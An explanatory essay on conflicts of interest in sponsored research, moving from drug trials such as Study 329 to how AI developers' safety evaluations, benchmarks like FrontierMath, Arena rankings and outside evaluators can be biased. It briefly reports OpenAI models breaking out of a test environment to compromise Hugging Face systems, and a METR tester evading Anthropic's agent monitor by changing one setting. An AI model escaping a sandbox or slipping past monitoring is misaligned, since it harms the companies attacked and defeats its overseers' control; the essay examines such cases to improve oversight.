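Rivals sometimes provide a check without anyone arranging it, as the makers of the schizophrenia drugs did by testing one another's products. But two biased trials do not average out to an accurate result, and many products have no rival with a reason to test them. For example, no company stood to make much money by showing that bisphenol A was harmful at low doses.

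In 2013 the philosopher Justin Biddle proposed that regulators such as the FDA organise hearings on controversial drugs, whether new or already on sale. One group of experts would argue for the drug and another against it before a panel of judges. Biddle adapted the idea from the "science court" that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had called for in the 1960s and 1970s. Biddle argues that commercial money has left medicine with too little dissent, so an institution has to guarantee some.

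In the heart drug case, such a hearing could have forced the expert panel to answer its critics. But the opponents would need the company's data and enough money to analyse them. Otherwise, the hearing would favour the better-prepared side. A permanent opponent can also make settled questions look open, as the even-handed reporter did in Weatherall and colleagues' model. Judges would have to weigh the evidence instead of giving each side equal credit, and someone would have to choose judges neither side controlled.

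### What effective criticism needs

Elliott (2018), in *Addressing Industry-Funded Research with Criteria for Objectivity*, considers transparency, reproducibility and effective criticism as marks of objective research. He concludes that transparency and reproducibility have significant limitations for industry-funded work, and that effective criticism is a better guide to improving it.

Study 329 supports this point. The article reported that both main outcomes had failed, and outsiders later reproduced the company's figures for them. The trial's evidence on whether the drug worked was therefore fairly transparent and reproducible, but its conclusion was unjustified. Repeating the bisphenol A study with the same rats would not have helped either. In both cases, somebody had to argue that the results did not support the conclusion.

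The philosopher Helen Longino, whose work Elliott cites, argues that criticism is effective only if a community has recognised places to publish it, responds to it, shares standards for judging it, and does not let status or power decide who gets heard. Critics of sponsored research also need data, expertise and money. The reanalysts of Study 329 had the expertise and the data, though in an awkward format, and the *British Medical Journal* published their work. But they had no grant, so they could check only a third of the patients' forms.

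The journal that had published the original article was much slower to respond. GSK agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, some of them about promoting Paxil for adolescents. Yet the article carried no warning until September 2025, when other papers had already cited it 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The critics had made their case in print ten years earlier but could not make the journal answer it. The warning came shortly after a lawyer sued to have the article retracted, and it did not say what the concerns were. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and that the journal was still reviewing the article. According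 to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*, the lawyer has since sued again, this time to make the publisher warn customers before they buy access.

Access to data can also be one-sided. Manuela Fernández Pinto makes this objection to the open science movement in her contribution to *Public research and private knowledge* (Leefmann, Böttcher and colleagues, 2023). The movement promotes transparency and sharing, but it has concentrated on publicly funded research and encouraged partnerships with companies. She argues that it therefore helps commercialise science without fixing the problems of commercial research.

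The air pollution dispute led to a clear example of this imbalance, the Shelby Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1998. It lets the public request data from federally funded research that the government has used in making rules. Companies can use it to examine a university's data, but it gives the university no access to theirs. Fernández Pinto's objection is a good reason to extend duties to share data to private research, but a weaker one for abandoning them. The Harvard study had more support after its reanalysis than before.

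Independent funding has problems too. Hughes and colleagues found that 78% of the industry-funded trials in their sample had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with 41% of the others. *Public research and private knowledge* describes an argument by Vlasta Sikimić that public funding can threaten the integrity of science in similar ways and may favour elite institutions.

Publicly funded researchers can also depart from their protocols. The US National Institute of Mental Health paid for STAR\*D, an influential trial of what to try when an antidepressant fails. *Restoring STAR\*D* (Xu, Kim et al., 2025) reports that the trial's major publications departed from the planned analysis, and that earlier reanalyses found fewer recoveries than those publications had reported. Some of STAR\*D's researchers had ties to drug companies, so the case does not show what happens without any commercial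 interest. But no company controlled the trial, and it still took outsiders with the protocol and the patients' data to find the discrepancies.

Disclosure still matters in all these arrangements because critics have to know who holds the data, what the researchers planned and which interests might have influenced the work. The reanalysts needed the protocol to restore Study 329, but it did not help patients until someone compared it with the article. When a sponsored study discloses everything, readers should therefore ask whether anyone with the skill to find faults and no reason to overlook them has used that information to check the study.

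## Reading an AI developer's safety evaluation

Companies that develop AI models also test them for dangers, and outsiders repeat few of these tests. Developers report many of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. A system card is much like a drug company's report on its own drug. The developer picks the tests, runs most of them and usually benefits if the results support a release. It can also publish the card without approval from a journal editor or peer reviewer.

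### Where the developer's choices enter

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Its staff turn this question into tasks they can score, such as questions about laboratory methods. They give the tasks to one version of the model, with certain instructions, tools and computing time. They compare the score with a threshold and decide what safeguards the model needs. Then they choose which results to put in the system card.

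A developer first chooses which risks to test for. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports by developers on new models and 248 outside sources. It found that the developers' reporting on social impacts, such as bias, privacy and environmental effects, was sparse and often superficial. Sound work on one risk can draw attention away from another, as with the research on exercise that food companies paid for.

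A model may do well on a biology exam and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory, or the reverse. If a card reports only the exam score, readers can't tell how much the model would help with laboratory work.

Testers also decide how hard to push the model to show what it can do, which AI researchers call elicitation. For example, the research institute Epoch AI runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, models can write and run computer code and use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem. A lower token limit or counting only one attempt could reduce the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 hardest problems in each of two runs, but not the same 6. It scored 13% on each run, or 17% if solving a problem in either run counted.

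A developer that wants to advertise its model's mathematical skill has an incentive to try hard to bring it out, but in a test for dangerous abilities, less effort gives a more reassuring result. A test done with little effort resembles the bisphenol A studies in rats that barely responded to oestrogen. A positive control would help here too, by showing that the testers' method brings out the ability in a model already known to have it.

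Which version of a model was tested can matter as much as how it was tested, because a result from an early version may not hold for the one customers get. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what eight developers had disclosed about outside testing, partly from the companies' own survey answers. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI had given outside testers both early versions of GPT-5 and the final release candidates.

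Some developers also let testers use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If testers have only the ordinary model, a low score may mean that it refused to help, not that it was unable to. In that case, the score understates how much help someone could get by finding a way around the refusals. OpenAI and xAI provided helpful-only versions, while Google DeepMind went no further than giving its testers Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

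Finally, the developer controls the write-up. OpenAI had the final say over what its system cards included from outside evaluators' reports. Google DeepMind's staff wrote the reports on outside tests and did not name the testers. The institute's comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### Who runs the tests and who pays

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Most of the outside evaluators' funding came from a small group of philanthropies, companies and governments.

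The 68% figure shows that most of the evidence in these cards comes from the organisation with the most to gain from it. It does not mean that two-thirds of the results are unreliable. A developer's own staff know the model best and can usually test it more thoroughly than an outside evaluator with a few weeks' access. The figure also gives a minor test the same weight as one that decided a release.

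The study could map only the funding that evaluators and funders had disclosed, so it may have missed financial ties between evaluators and developers. In social media research, public records revealed industry ties in more than twice as many papers as the papers' own disclosures did. Nobody has made a similar comparison for the 75 system cards.

Readers could worry less about who ran a test if others had repeated it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models, covering abilities of all kinds as well as safety. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers often cannot tell, because 96.5% of the results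 lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. On tests that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests ability rather than safety, but it is the best-documented case of a developer paying for a test of its own model. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of them. No other model had solved more than about 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's role in funding the test became public the same day.

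The dispute became serious in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch AI complained in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had not known about the funding. Within days, Meyer (2025) covered the critics' reaction in the *Fortune* article *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company as the funder, and had received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many never heard this.

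The delay concealed both OpenAI's funding and its access to the solutions. Some mathematicians would have wanted to know about the funding before they agreed to write problems. The access matters much more to someone reading the score, because a company that has the solutions could train its model on them, which funding alone would not allow. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December but did not explain the access for another month, so until then even readers who knew about the funding would have missed the main reason for caution.

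Even if Epoch AI had disclosed everything in November, readers still could not have known whether OpenAI had used the problems to improve o3. An OpenAI researcher denied it, and Epoch AI said the company had agreed not to train on them, but the agreement was only verbal. Readers also would not have known how OpenAI had run the test or whether the problems were sound. Later checks provided some evidence on all three questions.

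Epoch AI ran the first check in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 to the public. The model scored about 10%. In a statement quoted in *Nobody's Perfect*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have reached 25% by using more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The 25% could therefore be a real result but a poor guide to the model that customers received.

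A tester can check whether access to the answers helps by comparing scores on problems the developer has seen with scores on problems it hasn't. Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still see the questions. His objection is reasonable because a company could hire mathematicians to solve the problems or train its model on similar ones.

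Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 questions in the hardest set, and their solutions, from OpenAI. Across its two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved 5 of these 20 (25%), compared with 3 of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%). The numbers are small, but they give no sign that access to the problems helped. Readers knew from the disclosure that OpenAI might have had an advantage, and Epoch AI could check for one because it had withheld some of the problems.

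Many of the benchmark's problems also contained errors, a more basic fault that was unrelated to access. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new version, released in June, corrected 135 problems and dropped another 12, together 42% of the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar. Even a prompt funding statement could not have warned readers about these errors.

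Epoch AI has changed its disclosure practices considerably since the dispute. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. FrontierMath's web page now carries a permanent notice about OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. It also states that Epoch AI seeks full editorial independence and invests some of its money in AI companies' shares. The list gives amounts for donations but not for this paid work, and may omit jobs worth less than $30,000. Still, Epoch AI now discloses far more about its interests than most system cards do about their evaluators.

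### A thorough conflict statement

Even an excellent disclosure doesn't establish whether the research is reliable. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), researchers from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security for developers and governments, listed priorities for protecting AI systems. In an unusually frank statement of interests, they explain that several recommendations, such as standards for security testing and protocols for auditing AI companies, match services that Irregular sells and could expand its market. Two of the authors founded Irregular and own shares in it. The company's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings.

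The recommendations could have come about in two ways. The authors may have founded a security testing company because they had good reasons to think AI needed more security testing, and the experts they interviewed may have agreed. Or Irregular's researchers may have framed the interviews, perhaps unintentionally, so that their own line of work ranked near the top. The statement would be equally accurate in both cases.

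Besides making a disclosure, RAND chose reviewers with no financial stake in the recommendations, gave them the full statement, and asked them to check whether the methods favoured the authors' businesses. Gekker and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers examine a paper more closely when they know about its authors' conflicts of interest. But the large randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* found that disclosing conflicts had no clear effect on reviewers' ratings. RAND's reviewers had more specific instructions than the journal's, which may have helped. Readers could judge better if they saw the reviewers' answers, or a ranking by experts who worked from questions that Irregular had no part in writing.

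### Publishing the best of ten

A developer can also mislead readers with accurate results by choosing which ones to publish. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model and publishes a ranking that AI companies advertise.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many private variants of a model on the site before making one public. They identified 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. One of Meta's models then entered the public ranking in second place.

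Suppose a developer tests ten variants that are all equally good, each with a true score of 1,200. Because each variant gets a limited number of votes, its measured score will be somewhat too high or too low by chance. Let the standard deviation of this noise, σ, be 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, its expected value is

1,200 + 1.54σ ≈ 1,215.

The model that scored 1,215 is no better than the nine variants the developer dropped, even though real users cast every vote and nobody changed any numbers. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring variant is 0.56σ with two variants, about 2σ with 27, and 2.25σ with 50.

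Singh and colleagues tried this on the site with two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference between them. That is true, but it supports the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of the two scores gains from a difference that is only noise.

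Arena had a stronger objection to the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula above then implies noise of about 5 points, half as much as in the example. This is plausible because quadrupling the votes halves the noise.

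Arena also argued that the gain fades as new users vote on the released model. If the model in the example receives three times as many new votes as it had when the developer chose it, the expected excess falls from about 15 points to about 4. If the variants really differ, private testing also helps the developer find the best one, which benefits users if the developer releases it.

Both sides had something at stake. Most of Singh's co-authors worked at the time of the study for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this. Arena, which was defending its own ranking, said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025.

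In an earlier reply, Arena had stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that this did not address developers choosing which model to release based on its score. Arena later promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models at once. The label would not apply to the developer in the example, which tested exactly 10.

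The same selection could do more damage in a system card, where no new votes arrive to correct the score. If ten variants of a model each give dangerous answers to 4% of harmful requests, and the developer tests each variant on 500 requests, the lowest measured rate will average about 2.7%. A card that reports only this rate makes the model look about a third safer than it is. Testing the chosen variant on 500 new requests would remove this bias.

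*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar habit into a computer simulation of AI companies, customers and regulators. A developer's published score never falls, because only a new best result replaces it. In the simulation, keeping test questions private brought scores closer to customers' actual satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few. The simulation can't show how often this happens in practice, but the result is a reason not to treat private questions as a complete remedy.

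### Which reporting rules bind

Several groups have proposed standards for reporting AI evaluations. Some items in these standards only require a developer to describe its conduct, so it can satisfy them truthfully whatever it did. A binding item rules out some conduct, and someone can reject the result if the developer breaks it.

Canada's innovation department (ISED) published *What information should AI evaluators share?* on behalf of an international network of government AI institutes. The guidance asks evaluators to state a test's purpose, its method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. This would improve many system cards. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may not be better. But a developer could supply all five items for the best of ten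 variants and leave out the other nine.

*Audit Cards* (2025), an earlier proposal, also covers the evaluators' identity, their access to resources, the integrity of the process and any review. A report that fully covered these points would have disclosed OpenAI's access to FrontierMath.

Reuel and colleagues developed Evaluation Cards, a system that gathers published information about a test into a standard record. Every field is optional because earlier forms took so much work that few people filled them in. The researchers leave promises made before a test, such as which results will count, to preregistration. The cards can therefore show that a detail is missing from the public record, but not that a developer ran a test and never published it.

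Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more demanding code with eight principles, one of which is independent verification. Navaie also piloted a related survey of ten papers on AI safety. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The contrast is still informative, because authors can describe a paper's limitations without outside help.

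| Proposal | What it mainly asks developers or researchers to describe | What it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| ISED | Purpose, method, model version, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Nothing, since evaluators decide whether to follow it |
| *Audit Cards* | Who tested the model, with what access and under what review | Nothing, unless someone makes the report compulsory |
| Reuel and colleagues | Settings, test details and who reported the result | Nothing, since every field is optional |
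| Navaie | Uncertainty, and how much evidence is public | Unverified safety claims, if journals or funders insist on the code |
| Singh and colleagues | Which models the site has removed | Hidden scores, and more than a set number of private variants |

The proposals from Singh and colleagues come closest to being binding. They want Arena to publish the score of every variant a developer submits, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena could enforce both rules by refusing to list a model, much as journal editors enforced registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials. Nobody has the same power over a system card, which a developer can publish on its own website. Navaie hopes that journals, funders and laboratories will adopt the code, and accepts that the first adopters could be at a disadvantage.

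Navaie also says that the code is meant to make safety claims easier to audit and does not certify any AI system as safe.

### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

A drug stays the same for decades, so a correction can still help patients years later. Outsiders reanalysed Study 329 fourteen years after its publication, when doctors were still prescribing paroxetine. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so a correction that takes a year may concern a model that few people still use. Outside testers also have little time before a release. The longest continuous access OpenAI reported for GPT-5 was between two and three weeks.

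A released model is much easier to test than a drug. Epoch AI published its own result for o3 within days of the public release, while repeating a drug trial takes years. A reader who can wait a few weeks for outside results may therefore learn more from them than from reading the system card more closely.

Another difference is that some details are dangerous to publish. ISED advises evaluators to withhold questions that would teach someone to make a weapon, and instructions for getting around a model's safeguards. A missing method is a reason for suspicion in a drug trial, but in a test for biological risks it may be a sensible precaution or it may hide a weak test, and the public can't tell which. ISED suggests giving sensitive material to trusted bodies such as government institutes. Other readers then have to rely on those bodies' judgement, but at least someone outside the company has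 seen the test.

Secrecy can also make a test more reliable. If a developer trains its next model on published questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. ISED therefore recommends keeping some questions private. Drug trials don't have this problem, because publishing the protocol doesn't change how a patient's body responds to the drug.

The developer's interests are also harder to predict. A drug company usually wants its drug to look safe and effective. An AI developer may want its model to look safe, but Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have also used somewhat frightening results to their advantage, because a dangerous ability is impressive. A reader who assumes that every system card understates risk could therefore be wrong about some of them.

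Developers also have reasons to look for failures before their customers or enemies find them. A company that wants early warning needs sensitive tests, and its private results may be more reliable than the selection it publishes. If it had to publish every exploratory test, its staff might run fewer. A developer could instead name in advance the tests that will decide whether it releases a model, publish all of those results, and keep the rest private. An outsider would still need enough access to confirm that the developer had kept to its list.

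## Judging whether an outside AI evaluator is independent

AI developers increasingly promise to let outsiders do this checking. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators in its offices, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar commitment. Later that month, executives of both companies and four others signed a White House document of voluntary safety steps. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the document did not specify how these reviews should work.

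An outside evaluation can make a developer's safety claims more reliable, or it can merely add a respected name to them. To tell which, a reader needs to know who chose and paid the evaluator, what it could examine and for how long, who could change or block its report, and what happened when it found something unwelcome.

### Who chooses the evaluator

At present, the AI developer usually chooses its own evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another.

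Suppose a model has a serious flaw and any one evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it quietly hires three and publishes only the most favourable report, its chance rises to 49%, assuming the evaluators' errors are independent. That holds even if all three are honest and the published report names its funder and describes its methods in full.

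The small number of qualified AI evaluators limits this kind of shopping, but a developer can still choose when to invite one. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. It therefore helps to know whether the developer approached other evaluators, and whether it committed to the review before it knew how the model would perform. It is a warning sign if an evaluator disappears from a developer's system cards without explanation, or if only some releases get an outside review.

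Kalkar and colleagues want an independent administrator to assign evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but it could not pick the one it expected to be lenient. This would not prevent every bias. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a Center for Democracy & Technology finding that many evaluators move in the same professional and social circles as developers' staff and think about AI risk in similar ways. An administrator choosing from such a group could easily assign someone with the same blind spots as the developer.

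### Who pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to please it. The AI Evaluator Forum addresses part of this problem in AEF-1, its 2025 standard for outside evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues cite the standard's recusal rule, under which people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly owns shares in it. The forum has since set conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. According to Charnock and colleagues, these rule out significant commercial ties and any payment that depends on the result.

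But an evaluator with no shares and a fixed fee may still want the next contract or hope to sell the company something else. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, much as US law has restricted financial auditors since 2002. Faculty, the first embedded evaluator under Anthropic's new commitment, is part of the consulting firm Accenture, so readers of Faculty's reports should ask what other business Accenture does with Anthropic, as well as what it earns from the evaluation.

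An evaluator that takes no money can still be dependent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or access to models never had more than partial independence. This is partly because the researchers' definition of independence includes being able to continue without a provider's approval. The definition is reasonable, though, because an evaluator that needs free access to a provider's next model could lose it by criticising the current one.

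Some proposals would pass developers' money to evaluators through a fund, much as the Health Effects Institute does for research on air pollution. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that leading developers pool their money, starting with members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then depend less on any one company. But the contributors would all benefit from mild findings, and they could stop contributing unless a law required them to continue.

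Kalkar and colleagues want such a law, and they would keep both companies and evaluators out of the fund's management. The fund would pay evaluators for completing each stage of the work. It would pay no bonus for a favourable result, and none for finding more failures, since that would encourage evaluators to exaggerate. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Most of the institutions this plan needs do not exist yet.

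Readers can ask how large the fee is, what share of the evaluator's income comes from AI developers, and what other business the evaluator has with them. A list of clients without amounts doesn't show how much income the evaluator would lose if a client left.

### What the evaluator can see

A clean result means little if the test could not have found the fault, as with the rats in the bisphenol A studies. Suppose half of all models have a certain flaw. When the flaw is present, an evaluator with deep access finds it 80% of the time and one with shallow access finds it 20% of the time. Neither reports a flaw that isn't there. A clean report then lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 17% if the evaluator had deep access, but only to 44% if the access was shallow.

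In Adan and colleagues' summary, AEF-1 requires that evaluators can at least put their own questions to a model freely, and ideally examine its internal workings. Evaluators also need enough time and computing power to follow up on what they find, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

Most outside evaluators have tested models only through an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. Some faults are almost impossible to find that way. In March 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) sent one staff member to work at Anthropic for three weeks, who tried to defeat part of the system that monitors the AI agents Anthropic uses in its own work. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws: changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which then escaped monitoring. METR called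 the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Being on site does not guarantee full access. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They had planned to spend two days there but stayed for six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under the original schedule, they would have had to base their report on the less complete records.

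An evaluator should list in its report what it requested and did not get. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give the evaluator a specific reason for each refusal. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators conclude that they had insufficient evidence, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. Readers should be wary if an evaluator reports "no evidence" of a problem without explaining whether its tests could have detected one.

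### Working inside the company

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside developers continuously, with about as much access as the company's own risk staff. A one-off review soon goes out of date because developers keep changing their models and monitoring. On-site evaluators can also compare official accounts with what employees tell them, and they can study sensitive material without taking it out of the building.

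The main objection is that evaluators with this much access have more to lose. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that such access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood provided some evidence of this. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged worrying that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This pressure did not require a threat, and a funding statement would not have revealed it.

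To limit such pressure, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before taking a job with a developer, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. They also point to other industries with resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps at least two at every nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for an agency with legal powers, and a plant's owner cannot send them away after a bad report, whereas AI evaluators can currently stay only as long as the developer lets them.

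Embedding evaluators makes them better at finding faults but may make them more cautious about reporting them. If an embedded evaluator reports a serious fault, readers have good reason to believe it, because the evaluator had the means to find the fault and an incentive to play it down. A report that mentions no serious faults is harder to interpret.

### Who can edit or block the report

Suppose outsiders carry out ten evaluations of a developer's models, and five are adverse. If the developer blocks publication of three of the adverse ones, the public sees seven reports, of which two are adverse. The rate of adverse findings then appears to be 29% instead of 50%. Every published report could still be accurate and fully disclose its funding and methods.

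In general, if a share *a* of evaluations is adverse and the developer blocks a share *b* of those, the adverse share of the published reports is

a(1 − b) / (1 − ab).

In the example, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.6, which gives 0.2/0.7, or 29%.

Charnock and colleagues discuss contracts with an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings but still require a public notice that the evaluation had taken place. Such notices, like entries in a trial registry, would show readers in the example that three of the ten reports were missing. Readers could then work out that between two and five evaluations had been adverse, and they would have reason to suspect the higher number.

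In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to their rivals.

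Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

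Reuters' sources were anonymous, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wants to approve some reports. A company with the right to approve a report can also block it, even if it rarely does. When Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, it said the details of access and reporting were still under discussion. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it could block the first report under its new commitment.

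Redactions are harder to judge because developers have good reasons to keep some details private. For example, a description of a gap in a company's monitoring could help an attacker. Amodei has proposed letting developers redact commercially sensitive information, among other things, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The two will often be hard to tell apart, since news of a serious fault can drive customers away.

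In the Hugging Face investigation, the terms let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR and Redwood reported that they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback, but that it otherwise lost nothing important to their conclusions. Such an assurance is valuable because only someone who has seen the missing material can give it. Readers should look for that assurance, for marks showing where material was cut, and for a rule on who decides what is confidential.

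### What follows an unwelcome finding

METR has also published a finding that went against a developer. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could still be very low, but readers did not have enough evidence to be as confident as Anthropic was.

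METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it prepared a second review that accounted for the planned changes. It published both reviews with an explanation of the differences and recommended that readers use the original review (METR, 2026). This lets readers see how METR judged Anthropic's argument before the company could improve it.

Publishing a finding does not ensure that anyone acts on it. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, the company fixed one monitoring bug within 24 hours, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic refuses to fix a problem. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for the developer's response, and serious or unresolved problems to go to the board. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected any others. Readers can check whether the developer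 has published such a response and whether the evaluator returns after a critical report.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Global News, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

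Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

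In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI refers to a significant breach beyond what the researchers had described, but does not explain what it was. The public evidence does not show whether the company found serious misconduct that it prefers not to discuss in public or punished people for being too open with an evaluator.

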